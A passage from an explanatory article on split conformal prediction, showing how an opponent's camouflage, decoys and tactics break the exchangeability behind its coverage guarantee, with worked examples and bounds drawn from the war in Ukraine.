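# How adversary adaptation breaks the exchangeability behind conformal prediction coverage

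## How split conformal prediction promises coverage

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for quantifying the uncertainty in a model's predictions. With a classifier (a program that sorts inputs such as photographs or radar signals into categories), it replaces the single best guess with a prediction set, a list of labels that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses in advance, often 90%, called the coverage. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed the method in the late 1990s, and Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues described split conformal prediction, now the most widely used version, in 2002. The split version works with any classifier, accurate or not, and needs no retraining.

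Split conformal prediction requires the labelled examples used to calibrate it and the cases it meets later to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. An opponent in a war has every reason to break this condition. Its crews can repaint vehicles, put out decoys, change how their radars transmit or switch tactics after the other side has collected its examples. How much of the 90% coverage remains depends on what they changed and by how much.

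### Scores that look like probabilities

An image classifier computes one number for each label on its list. A last step, the softmax, turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1, so a picture might get 0.95 for tank, 0.03 for truck and 0.02 for bus. The 0.95 means "95% sure" only if, among all the pictures that get a 0.95, the top label is correct 95 times in 100, and the softmax doesn't guarantee this. The outputs are the network's estimates of how probable each label is, and Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) warn in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that these estimates may be badly overfitted to the training data.

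A model's confidence can be too high or too low, so a user cannot correct it by always subtracting ten points. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that older image networks moved clearly towards overconfidence when the images changed, while ConvNeXt, a newer design, stayed underconfident even under severe changes.

One can also build a set directly from a network's probabilities, by adding labels from the most probable down until they total at least 0.90. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) reports results for this method with nine standard networks on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. The sets contained the true label in 88.5% to 89.6% of cases, depending on the network. Coverage was this close to 90% under favourable conditions, because the researchers had already corrected the networks by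 temperature scaling (dividing the raw outputs by one fitted number before the softmax), using held-out images from the same collection. No theorem limits how far coverage can fall below 90% under other conditions.

### From scores to a prediction set

Split conformal prediction uses softmax scores only to rank how well labels fit, because their scale may be unreliable. It then uses labelled data to measure how badly the true label typically fits. The method is called "split" because it uses separate data to train the classifier and to set the cut-off.

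1. Hold out n labelled examples that the classifier never saw in training. These are the calibration set.
2. For each of them, compute the nonconformity score of its true label, a number that is larger the worse the label fits the input according to the model. The simplest choice is one minus the softmax probability of that label.
3. Choose an error rate α, sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up. This is the threshold.
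4. For a new input, compute the score of every label on the list and return all labels that score at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If that score is 0.82, the set includes every label with a softmax probability of at least 0.18. If a new picture gets 0.50 for tank, 0.30 for infantry fighting vehicle, 0.12 for self-propelled gun, 0.06 for truck and 0.02 for bus, the operator sees "tank or infantry fighting vehicle".

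The n+1 in the formula counts the new case along with the calibration examples, which matters when there are few of them. With eight examples and α = 0.1, the threshold would have to be the ninth smallest of eight scores. No such score exists, so the prediction set must include every label to guarantee coverage. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine examples to exclude any label, and with nine the threshold is the largest score in the calibration set.

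### Three ways to score a label

The choice of score does not affect the coverage guarantee, but it does affect how large the prediction sets are and which cases get the large ones. Most experiments on image classifiers use one of three scores.

The threshold score defined above, one minus the softmax probability, is often abbreviated as THR or LAC. It gives the smallest sets on average, but according to Angelopoulos and Bates it tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones too often. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) explains that this happens because the same probability cut-off applies both to inputs where one label takes nearly all the probability and to inputs where the probability is spread over many labels.

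The adaptive prediction sets (APS) method sorts the labels from most to least probable and scores each label by adding up the probabilities down to and including its own. In the full version, the label's own probability is first multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, which breaks ties and keeps the score from jumping in large steps. If the softmax probabilities were perfect, the right cut-off for 90% coverage would be close to 0.90. Because they aren't, the cut-off is computed from the calibration set and might be 0.93, for instance.

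APS tends to produce large prediction sets when there are many labels. Probabilities far down the list are tiny and their order is mostly noise, so the true label is sometimes deep in the tail, and the threshold has to rise to include it. Regularized adaptive prediction sets, or RAPS, add a penalty to the APS total for low-ranked labels. For a label at rank o, the penalty is λ × (o − k_reg) if o is greater than k_reg and zero otherwise, where the user picks λ and k_reg. On ImageNet with a ResNeXt-101 network, Angelopoulos and colleagues measured 90.0% coverage for both methods, but the sets averaged 19.7 labels per image with APS and 2.0 with RAPS.

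The table shows the results of all three on the earlier picture. The thresholds are invented, APS is computed without its random fraction, and RAPS uses λ = 0.1 and k_reg = 2.

| Label | Softmax | Threshold score | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Infantry fighting vehicle | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Self-propelled gun | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.02 |
| Truck | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
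| Bus | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Threshold from calibration | | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Labels in the set | | 2 | 3 | 2 |

### What the guarantee says

If the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, then

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

The lower limit holds for any classifier, score and sample size. The upper limit also requires that no two scores tie. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the exact coverage without ties as k/(n+1), which is 90/100 in the running example. With 100 calibration examples instead of 99, k becomes 91 and the coverage becomes 91/101, or 90.1%.

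The coverage guarantee holds for any classifier, but a bad classifier produces large prediction sets. If the scores were random noise, the procedure would return a random set of labels large enough to contain the true one 90% of the time, but too large to be useful.

Exchangeability concerns only the calibration examples and the new cases, so the classifier may have learned from quite different data. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-V2, a smaller image collection that differs from the one the networks trained on. ResNeXt-101 named the right category for 79.3% of the ordinary ImageNet test images but only 67.8% of the new ones. With 5,000 of the new images as the calibration set, RAPS still covered 89.9%, though its average set grew from 2.0 labels to 6.2. An out-of-date model therefore makes the prediction sets less precise, whereas an out-of-date calibration set undermines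 the coverage itself, and the output may not show it.

### What it leaves open

The 90% is marginal coverage, an average over all cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example with two groups, one making up 90% of the population and the other 10%. A method that always covers the large group and never covers the small one has exactly 90% coverage. If the large group were supply trucks and the small one missile launchers, the method would still have 90% coverage even though its prediction set for a launcher never included "launcher".

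An operator hunting launchers cares about class-conditional coverage, the coverage within one true class. One version of the procedure guarantees it by sorting the calibration examples by true class, computing a separate threshold for each class, and including a label in the set if its score is at or below the threshold for its class. Each class then needs its own calibration examples, and a class with fewer than nine (at α = 0.1) has no finite threshold, so its label has to go into every set. This could realistically happen with rare enemy equipment. The same method works for conditions such as day and night, provided the user can see which condition applies.

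Split conformal prediction does not guarantee 90% coverage for each individual input. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their textbook that when inputs vary continuously, any method with that guarantee for all possible data distributions must include each label, at every input, with probability at least 90%. Such a method would be as informative as one that returns every label nine times out of ten and no labels the tenth time.

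In their ImageNet experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that coverage varied widely with the size of the prediction set. For ResNet-152, with RAPS at λ = 0.1 and k_reg = 5, overall coverage was 90%, but it was 92% for the 10,476 images with at most one label in the set and 71% for the 1,436 images with seven to ten. An analyst who assumed that a longer list was more likely to contain the true label would have been wrong.

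Coverage also depends on which calibration set was drawn. The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets one might have collected, but a user in the field has one set and one threshold, and the coverage of that threshold over all future cases can be above or below 90%. For independent data and scores without ties, the distribution of this coverage is known. In the running example it is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 0.90 and a variance of α(1−α)/(n+2) = 0.09/101, so the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration draws leave the true coverage below 90%, and about 6% leave it below 85%. With 1,000 calibration examples, roughly the number Angelopoulos and Bates recommend, the standard deviation falls to about one point and coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

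A user can protect against an unlucky calibration set by choosing a higher threshold. Using the 94th smallest of 99 scores instead of the 90th lowers the chance that true coverage falls below 90% to about 6%. It also raises average coverage to 94%, but the prediction sets get larger. The 6% figure requires independent draws from one distribution. Exchangeability alone guarantees the average coverage, but it does not keep the coverage from a single calibration set close to that average.

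### Why defence laboratories are interested

Conformal prediction can attach a stated error rate to an existing model without access to the model's internals, which appeals to organisations that must approve software before anyone relies on it. The US Army Research Office part-funded the work on RAPS. In Britain, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research agency, ran a trial reported in *The Uncertain Object* (Copley, Finlay and Hiett, 2024), which was presented in Milan in September 2024.

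The trial dealt with intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, where sensors now deliver more images than analysts can review. The analysts are usually looking for a few objects in mostly empty scenes. The trial's motivating case was Tyche, a 150 kg satellite that UK Space Command had launched the month before. Tyche takes daytime images and video of the Earth's surface and processes them in orbit because its link to the ground has limited bandwidth. A model that decides what to send down should have a known error rate.

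The task was object detection, which is harder than plain classification because the model must find the objects in an image and draw a box around each. Copley and colleagues trained two YOLO v5 "nano" detectors, which are small enough to run on a light satellite. They trained one on Vision-1 satellite images with a resolution of 3.5 metres and the other on drone pictures of objects floating in water. A YOLO detector first proposes thousands of boxes per image and then discards most of them according to a few settings. The researchers chose those settings by conformal risk control, an extension of the method that limits an average loss instead of the rate of missed labels. One loss they used was the share of real objects that the detector misses, since intelligence staff generally regard a missed object as the most serious error. The user computes the loss on the calibration images and picks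 the setting that brings it just under α (under 0.0991 for α = 0.1 and 1,000 images). The guarantee again assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images.

The researchers tried α values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the drone pictures and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for the satellite images, which gives some idea of the difficulty. Even the strictest guarantee for the satellite images allowed the detector to miss three objects in ten on average. Both models gave some real objects scores near zero, so keeping those objects means keeping many false detections too, which the researchers worried would frustrate the analyst. In a separate experiment, they enlarged the boxes until each had an 80% chance of containing its whole object. This barely changed the boxes for many satellite detections, though with a poor detector the boxes could grow much larger.

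Copley and colleagues set out to quantify some of the uncertainty in trained detectors, compare loss functions and scores, and test the methods on typical reconnaissance data. Their conclusions went further. They call the approach a simple and effective way to expose a detector's uncertainty, and their slides include it among the verification and validation procedures for approving a model and releasing it into operational use. They foresee a plug-in tool within a wider test framework, and list monitoring satellite data for drift, to prompt retraining, as future work. A check before release uses the images available at that time, so the error rate it certifies applies to those images and to later ones that still resemble them.

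## Exchangeability and the coverage lost without it

The requirement that later images resemble the calibration images has an exact form. Let Z₁ to Zₙ be the calibration examples and Zₙ₊₁ the new case, where each Z consists of an input and its true label. These n+1 points are exchangeable if, for every reordering σ of the numbers 1 to n+1,

(Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n+1)) has the same joint distribution as (Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁).

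Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a more intuitive version, in which the order of the values is a random shuffle once one knows which values occurred. Suppose someone prints the running example's 99 calibration pictures and one field picture on cards, each with its true label, and mixes them up. If the points are exchangeable, even a player who knows exactly how the data arise has only a 1 in 100 chance of picking out the field card.

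### The proof and the premise that fails

The coverage guarantee rests on two premises, and the rest of the proof is counting.

1. The user fixes the score rule, including the classifier inside it, before seeing the calibration examples or the new case.
2. The n+1 points are exchangeable. The rule treats every point alike, so the n+1 scores of the true labels are exchangeable as well.
3. It follows that the new case's score is equally likely to land in any place when one sorts all n+1 scores. Without ties, its rank is 1, 2 and so on up to n+1, each with probability 1/(n+1).
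4. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when this rank is at most k. The threshold is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores. If the new score has rank k or lower, at most k−1 calibration scores lie below it, so it does not exceed the threshold. If it has rank k+1 or higher, at least k calibration scores lie below it, so it does.

This yields the coverage of k/(n+1) given earlier. Ties can only raise it.

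Exchangeability is the only premise that depends on how the opponent behaves. The counting holds for any hundred numbers, and the user controls the score rule, so that premise fails only if the user is careless, for instance by tuning the rule on the calibration set itself. A change in the opponent's behavior after calibration makes exchangeability false. If crews start hanging nets over their vehicles once the other side has collected its examples, 99 cards show bare vehicles and one shows a netted vehicle, and the player can pick out the field card at once. Its score is no longer equally likely to take every rank. If nets make the true label fit worse, ranks 91 to 100 together have a probability above 10%, and the excess is the lost coverage.

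*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) describes the same procedure as a series of permutation tests, which makes the failure easier to see. A permutation test checks whether a list of data would look unusual next to its own reorderings. The user attaches a candidate label to the new input, tests whether the resulting n+1 points are exchangeable, and keeps the label unless the test rejects. With exchangeable data, the test wrongly rejects the true label at most 10% of the time. With nets on the vehicles, the list containing the true label isn't exchangeable, so the test is correct to reject it. But the procedure drops the label after any rejection, because it can't distinguish a wrong label from a changed opponent.

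Switching to another method with the same guarantee would not help. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that any method guaranteeing 90% coverage for all exchangeable data is conformal prediction with some choice of score.

### Dependence, hostility and lucky changes

Exchangeable points all have the same distribution, but they need not be independent. Suppose an analyst shuffles 200 labelled pictures from one archive, calibrates on 100 and tests on the other 100. Each draw removes a picture from the pool and so affects later draws, but every order is equally likely, so the coverage guarantee holds. Most laboratory tests of conformal prediction work this way. Because the random split makes the data exchangeable by construction, coverage close to 90% on the test half confirms that the software works but is no evidence about coverage in the field.

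Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example of dependence that one can read as two positions, each holding a real vehicle or a decoy. The probability is 1/8 that both hold real vehicles, 1/8 that both hold decoys, and 3/8 for each of the two mixed arrangements. Swapping the positions leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the pair is exchangeable. But finding a decoy in one position lowers the chance of a decoy in the other from 1/2 to 1/4.

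Shared conditions also produce dependence. If a coin toss decides whether a whole campaign takes place in clear weather or in fog, its pictures all share the same weather, but they are still exchangeable because any mixture of exchangeable distributions is exchangeable. Bruno de Finetti, who began the statistical study of exchangeability in 1929, proved conversely that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture in which a distribution is picked at random and the data are then drawn independently from it. The coverage guarantee for the campaign is an average over both kinds of weather. It does not apply to a threshold computed in clear weather and used in fog, because fog then appears only in the last position and the sequence is no longer exchangeable.

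A hostile opponent does not by itself break the coverage proof. Suppose the opponent plays a mixed strategy, choosing at random with fixed probabilities, and hides each vehicle under a net with probability 30%. If it was already doing so when the other side collected its calibration data, old and new cases are exchangeable, however well the nets work, and the threshold accounts for netted vehicles. In an invented example, the prediction sets contain the true label for 70% of netted vehicles and 98.6% of bare ones, which averages to the promised 90%. Marginal coverage permits the low rate for netted vehicles because it guarantees only the average.

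If the opponent nets 60% of the vehicles instead of 30%, average coverage falls to 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 98.6%, or 81%, even though the nets, the classifier and the coverage within each group are unchanged. If the opponent runs out of nets, exchangeability also fails, but coverage rises to 98.6%. The prediction sets are then longer than necessary, because a fresh calibration would lower the threshold.

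Without further assumptions, a user cannot tell from the calibration data whether coverage will rise or fall when exchangeability fails. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a quantity whose random variation changes over time. Coverage falls if the variation grows, because new errors are then larger than the calibration errors, and rises if it shrinks.

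Exchangeability is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary for good coverage. Barber and colleagues construct an extreme example in which the right answer is "yes" with probability 0.5 + ε in even-numbered cases and 0.5 − ε in odd-numbered ones. With enough cases, comparing neighbours reveals that the order matters, and the sequence is about as far from exchangeable as a sequence can be. But the probability of "yes" differs by at most 2ε between any two cases, and with ε = 0.01 their result guarantees coverage of at least 86% for a target of 90%.

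They also measured the coverage lost to ordinary drift, using two and a half years of records of electricity prices, demand and transfers between two Australian states. The task was to predict the amount transferred, with a coverage target of 90%. They used "full" conformal prediction, which refits the model for each candidate answer instead of setting data aside, but relies on exchangeability in the same way. Coverage over the 3,444 time points was 85.2%, compared with 89.9% when they shuffled the same records into random order. Shuffling changes only the order of the records, so the difference is the coverage lost to drift. Coverage stayed well below target during a long middle stretch, when transfers were noisier, and then recovered.

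Differences in location can reduce coverage just as changes over time can. In a second experiment, Barber and colleagues predicted changes in the Democratic vote in American counties, training and calibrating on 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and testing on the other 1,957. The standard method's coverage was 74.3%, although, as in the first experiment, nobody was trying to defeat the predictions.

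### How much coverage a change costs

The size of the loss depends on the scores alone. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, start from the observation that any kind of shift affects coverage only through the distribution of the true labels' scores. Once the user has computed a threshold q,

coverage in the field = share of field cases whose true label scores at or below q.

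To see what a change does to this share, picture each target twice, once as it would have looked at calibration time and once as it looks now. Some targets had their true label in the prediction set before the change and have lost it; call them pushed out. Others have gained it and are pulled in. The remaining targets, whether the set contains their label both times or neither time, cancel when one subtracts the new coverage from the old. So

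coverage lost = share pushed out − share pulled in.

Suppose the prediction sets contain the true label for 900 of 1,000 targets. If a change removes the true label from 150 of those sets and adds it to 30 of the others, 780 sets contain it, and coverage falls by 12 percentage points. Coverage can end up anywhere from zero, if all 900 sets lose the true label and no others gain it, to 100%, if the other 100 gain it and none lose it.

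If the threshold gave exactly 90% coverage before the change, this loss equals the coverage gap, which is the promised coverage minus the coverage obtained. In the running example, the threshold gives 90% on average over calibration sets. A user whose calibration set happened to give only 87% has a gap of 15 points after the same change.

The identity has consequences that the classifier's accuracy does not show. In the running example, the prediction set includes every label with a softmax probability of at least 0.18. If repainting a tank lowers its probability for "tank" from 0.70 to 0.20, the classifier may now rank "truck" first, which counts as an accuracy error, but the set still contains "tank". A much smaller drop, from 0.20 to 0.15, removes "tank" from the set. Coverage is therefore most fragile when many targets have true-label probabilities just above 0.18. An opponent who degrades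 every picture slightly can then reduce coverage more than one who degrades a few pictures severely.

The sets can also give early warning that the identity does not capture. The tank at 0.20 is still covered, but its set, which might have held one label at calibration time, now holds two or three. The extra labels make the set less useful to the analyst even while coverage stays at 90%.

### Bounds on the loss

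The identity gives the exact loss but requires knowing how many targets crossed the threshold. A bound instead uses a measure of how much the old and new data differ, usually total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same values.

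The simplest bound on the lost coverage is the total variation distance between the calibration and field distributions. Coverage is the probability that the true label scores at or below the threshold, and the probability of any event differs between the two distributions by at most that distance. If the distance is 0.2, coverage falls by at most 20 percentage points. Correia and Louizos give this bound for calibration cases that all come from one distribution and field cases that all come from another.

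Barber and colleagues prove a more general version that makes no assumption about how the data depend on one another:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/(n+1).

dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the list of all n+1 scores before and after the new case trades places with calibration example i. If the data are exchangeable, the swap doesn't change the distribution, so every dᵢ is zero and the formula returns the original guarantee. For independent points, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the new case and example i, because the swap changes the list in two places. Because the formula is general, it gives a looser result when a simpler argument is available.

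Suppose that after calibration the opponent changes 20% of its targets so thoroughly that the prediction set never contains their true label. It picks them without regard to how well the classifier recognised them, so the other 80% keep their 90% coverage, and field coverage is 0.8 × 90%, or 72%. The total variation distance is at most 0.2, since four fifths of the field cases still come from the old distribution, so the simple bound guarantees at least 70% coverage. The version that doubles the distance guarantees about 50%, or 54% in a slightly sharper form that Barber and colleagues also prove.

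Coverage falls to 72% rather than 70% because the system was already missing two of every 20 changed targets, and changing those two did not reduce coverage. An opponent who knew which targets the classifier recognised, and changed only those, would lower coverage by the full 20 points, to 70%. So nobody can improve on the simple bound without more information about the opponent.

Lowering α gives little protection here. With a target of 99%, the same change reduces coverage to 0.8 × 99%, or about 79%. The error rate rises from 1% to about 21%, a far worse surprise for a user who chose 99% because errors had serious consequences.

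Comparing fewer events gives a tighter bound. Total variation considers every event, including ones such as "the score lies between 0.31 and 0.32 or between 0.57 and 0.58", but coverage depends only on events of the form "the score is at or below this cut-off". The largest difference over events of that form is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the widest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves and is never larger than the total variation distance. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) proves that, when the scores are independent and continuous and all calibration scores share one distribution, coverage falls below its target by at most this distance and exceeds it by at most this distance plus 1/(n+1).

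The two approaches can be compared on an artificial example where the calibration scores are fixed at evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, while the new score is drawn uniformly from that range. The total variation distance between a fixed point and a uniform distribution is 1, so the doubled bound allows a meaningless coverage loss of nearly 200 percentage points. But the cumulative curves almost coincide, so with a slightly higher threshold than usual, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov argument guarantees coverage of 90% minus 3/(2n), which is 88.5% for 99 calibration scores.

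The table shows both distances for four invented changes. All four use a coverage target of 90%, a threshold of 0.82 and a calibration set so large that the threshold hardly varies.

| Change after calibration | Actual coverage | Floor from total variation | Floor from Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of targets, picked at random, now score above every calibration score | 72% | 70% | 70% |
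| 20% of targets, picked at random, now score just above 0.82 | 72% | about 70% | 72% |
| 20% of targets, all previously covered, now score above 0.82 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Light haze lifts 60% of targets from scores below 0.01 to between 0.02 and 0.03 | 90% | 30% | 30% |

In the last row both bounds are far too pessimistic. No target crosses 0.82, so coverage does not change, but the share of targets scoring below 0.015 falls by 60 percentage points. Each bound has to hold for every threshold a user might have chosen, including 0.015. The haze example is plausible because modern networks often give their top label a probability above 0.99, which crowds the scores near zero, where small movements can make either distance large.

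Measuring the distance between raw inputs would be worse still because, as Barber and colleagues stress, the scores are what matters. If an army repaints all its vehicles, no new picture matches an old one, so the total variation distance between the old and new pictures is 1. Yet a classifier that relies on hull shape may produce nearly the same scores as before. How different the vehicles look to a person is therefore a poor guide to the coverage lost.

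### No guarantee against arbitrary change

Barber and colleagues and Correia and Louizos both note that, without further assumptions, no useful method can keep 90% coverage whatever the opponent does. If a method that sees only the old calibration data and the new input includes the label "launcher" less than 90% of the time for some input, the opponent can make every field case a launcher that looks like that input, and coverage falls below 90%. To be safe against all such arrangements, the method must include each label at least 90% of the time for every input. With five labels, its sets must hold at least 4.5 labels on average, compared with two in the running example.

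The same requirement arose for a guarantee that holds at each individual input, because in both problems the user asks for coverage on cases about which the calibration data may contain no information. Tibshirani and colleagues derive the limit for individual inputs from the classical result that a hypothesis test cannot reliably reject something its assumptions allow.

Real opponents are limited. A launcher has a certain length and weight, and disguising one as a bus in every picture would be difficult. The argument shows only that a useful guarantee has to limit the change, and that this limit must come from knowledge about the opponent. If the user assumes a total variation distance of at most 0.05 between the distributions before and after the change, computing the threshold for 95% coverage instead of 90% keeps coverage at 90% or more after the change. With 99 calibration examples, this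 means taking the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th.

A higher threshold can protect a 90% coverage guarantee only against changes that affect fewer than one target in ten. If the distance could be 0.10, the user would have to calibrate for 100% coverage, and only a set containing every label is certain to achieve that. For larger changes, the user must assume something about their form. For example, if only the mix of inputs has changed, weighting the calibration examples by a likelihood ratio can restore coverage.

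### Why the bounds are hard to use

Calculating either distance requires the distribution of scores in the field. Total variation is especially hard to estimate, and Correia and Louizos consider it impractical without the underlying probability densities. Two samples of continuous scores usually have no value in common, so comparing them directly would give a distance of 1 even if they came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is easy to compute from two samples, but the scores are those of the true labels, so someone has to find out what each field target was.

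A user with such labels hardly needs a bound. Checking 100 labelled field cases against their prediction sets estimates coverage directly. If the true coverage is 72%, the standard error is about 4.5 points, small enough to distinguish it from 90%. The same cases can also serve as a new calibration set, which restores the guarantee until the opponent adapts again.

More calibration data from before the opponent changed does not restore the lost coverage. A larger set only makes an unlucky draw less likely, and in the worked example the loss from the changed opponent stays at 18 points even with a million old examples. Paul and Kuchibhotla call the practical value of such corrections to conformal prediction debatable because the correction vanishes only if the two distributions converge.

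Correia and Louizos look for a way to bound coverage without the true labels. A classifier computes a score for every label, so the true label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. In the earlier example of a tank picture, the five scores run from 0.50 to 0.98 and the threshold is 0.82, so the true label's score could be on either side of it. Over many field pictures, coverage must therefore lie between the share of prediction sets that contain every label and the share that contain at least one. For a useful classifier, the first share is close to zero and the second close to 100%, so this range rules out almost no coverage values.

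Correia and Louizos also try a narrower range, between the score of a label drawn according to the model's own probabilities and the score of a label picked uniformly at random. In their image experiments the true label's score usually fell in this range, but they don't prove that it must. The most obvious way for it to fall outside is deception. If a launcher passes for a truck, the label "launcher" fits the picture worse than a label picked at random, which might be "truck". Correia and Louizos describe the bounds from unlabelled data as relatively loose, and use them mainly as a target to minimise when reweighting old calibration examples.

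Giving recent labels more weight can recover some of the lost coverage if new labels keep arriving. Barber and colleagues reran the electricity experiment with each record counting 1% less than the one after it, and coverage rose from 85.2% to 89.0%. For a sudden change in otherwise independent data, they show that the coverage gap with these weights is at most 0.99 to the power of the number of labelled cases seen since the change. This bound falls to 10 percentage points after about 230 cases and 5 points after about 300. The grid's operator learns the true transfer every half hour, but an analyst looking for launchers may wait weeks to learn what one vehicle was, and the opponent may have changed its nets again by then.

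The simple bound still has a practical use without labels, because the total variation distance is never larger than the share of targets that have changed, whatever the change was and whichever targets it affected. If intelligence estimates that 20% of the vehicles now carry nets, coverage is at least 70%, provided the estimate is right and nothing else has changed. The bound is uninformative when the opponent changes every target at once. If the whole fleet gets a new paint scheme, the share is 100% and the lower bound on coverage falls below zero, even if hardly any vehicle has crossed the threshold.

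## What opponents change: camouflage, decoys, emissions and tactics

The share of targets that an opponent has changed limits how much coverage can be lost, and public records of the war in Ukraine give dates and sometimes counts for such changes. Most of the cases here are Russian, because Ukrainian and Western observers publish what they see of Russian forces. Ukraine also uses deception. *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, a September 2024 article on the American defence news site The War Zone, describes Ukraine as the more prolific user of physical decoys.

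### What changes and what stays fixed

The joint distribution of inputs x and true labels y factors in two ways. It equals P(x) × P(y given x), how often each input occurs times how likely each label is for that input. It also equals P(y) × P(x given y), the mix of classes times how inputs in each class look. Methods that restore coverage without new labels usually need one of these factors to stay fixed, so it matters which one the opponent has changed.

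| What the opponent changes | Example | What a correction can still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Input distribution, P(x) | Vehicles move from steppe to forest | The label given the input, if this is pure covariate shift |
| Class mix, P(y) | More trucks, fewer launchers | The appearance of each class, if this is pure label shift |
| Appearance of a class, P(x given y) | Nets over launchers | Nothing in general |
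| List of classes | A drone type that nobody had catalogued | Nothing, since no prediction set can contain the right label |

A new class mix or a new appearance also changes P(x), so an analyst can't tell which row applies just by noticing that field pictures look different.

### Camouflage and added structures

In the spring of 2023 Russia's Black Sea Fleet began painting the bows and sterns of its warships black, which makes a ship look shorter in some conditions. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton describes this as an attempt to deceive, since the paint doesn't hide the ship, and dates the first report, about the frigate Admiral Essen, to 22 June (*Russian Navy's New Deceptive Camouflage To Protect Kalibr-Armed Warships*). Sky News' *Camouflaged ships and fake planes* (2023) reports that five ships in a fleet of around 30 were repainted between 26 May and 4 July. Naval News' *New Technology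 Sees Through Russian Attempt to Hide Ships from Ukraine* lists further ships, bringing the total to seven.

Seven of the 30 ships, or 23%, had the new paint. If every ship were equally likely to appear in an image, the simple bound would limit the loss of coverage to 23 percentage points. That limit does not apply to coverage within a single class. The seven included both Admiral Grigorovich-class frigates then in the Black Sea. The class's lead ship was elsewhere, and Turkey's closure of the straits kept Russia from bringing it back, as the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukrainian Strikes Have Changed Russian Naval Operations in the Black Sea* recounts. The seven also included all three Buyan-M missile corvettes. In those two classes, 100% of the targets had changed, so the bound guarantees no coverage.

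How long Russia took to respond depends on what it was responding to. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* connects the paint with Storm Shadow, a cruise missile whose infrared seeker compares the scene in front of it with stored images. Britain announced on 11 May 2023 that it was supplying the missile, six weeks before the first report of a painted ship. Sutton doubts the connection. His *Russian Navy's Deceptive Camouflage In Black Sea Not Effective Against Infrared* compares two recordings of the patrol ship Sergei Kotov, whose black areas are obvious to an ordinary camera but not noticeable in infrared. He thinks the paint was mainly meant for satellites, in which case the six weeks may be a coincidence.

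Repainting a ship changes how its class looks to a daylight camera but leaves it nearly unchanged to an infrared one. Naval News reports that paint also has little effect on software that identifies ship classes in radar satellite images, though it gives no figures. So the same repainted ship can make one system lose its coverage while another keeps it.

The fleet has kept changing since. *Russian Navy Reverts To Dazzle Camouflage To Hide From Drones* (Sutton, 2026) describes two missile corvettes photographed at Kronstadt in July 2026 with white rectangles on black bows, chevrons or other high-contrast markings further aft, and extensive anti-drone netting. Ukrainian drones had badly damaged another corvette in dry dock there on 3 June, although Sutton doesn't claim that the strike prompted the new paint. Crews had earlier removed side numbers, blackened bows and sterns, hung nets and put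 up cages. Sutton judges the results generally poor, but camouflage that works poorly against people can still change a classifier's scores, and each of these measures made the older pictures a little less representative.

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) notes that planes and vessels are hard to cover with nets. Russian ground crews at the Engels-2 bomber base put car tyres on their aircraft instead, and a satellite image of 28 August 2023 shows them on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95. A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, confirmed that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings, but she gave no error rate. She also described a hypothetical case in which retraining takes six months and the opponent puts something else on the wings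 the next day, so the new model fails too.

Since the spring of 2024, some Russian tanks have carried sheet-metal shells that hide most of the turret and hull. The Ukrainian publication *Defense Tech Monthly* (Snake Island Institute, 2025) was still covering new improvised tank protection in December 2025. A shell hides the shape that a person or a program would use to tell a tank from a shed, so it changes the appearance of the class "tank". It may also change P(y given x), because a picture that used to mean "shed" can now mean "tank".

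### Decoys and the mix of targets

Russia's use of decoy drones against Ukraine combines several of these changes. *Operation False Target*, an Associated Press investigation from November 2024, traces it to a Russian plan of late 2022 to send unarmed drones along with the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds under the name Geran. A factory in Tatarstan began producing the decoys in 2024. By November of that year they made up more than half of the drones sent against Ukraine, according to a person familiar with Russian production and a Ukrainian electronics specialist.

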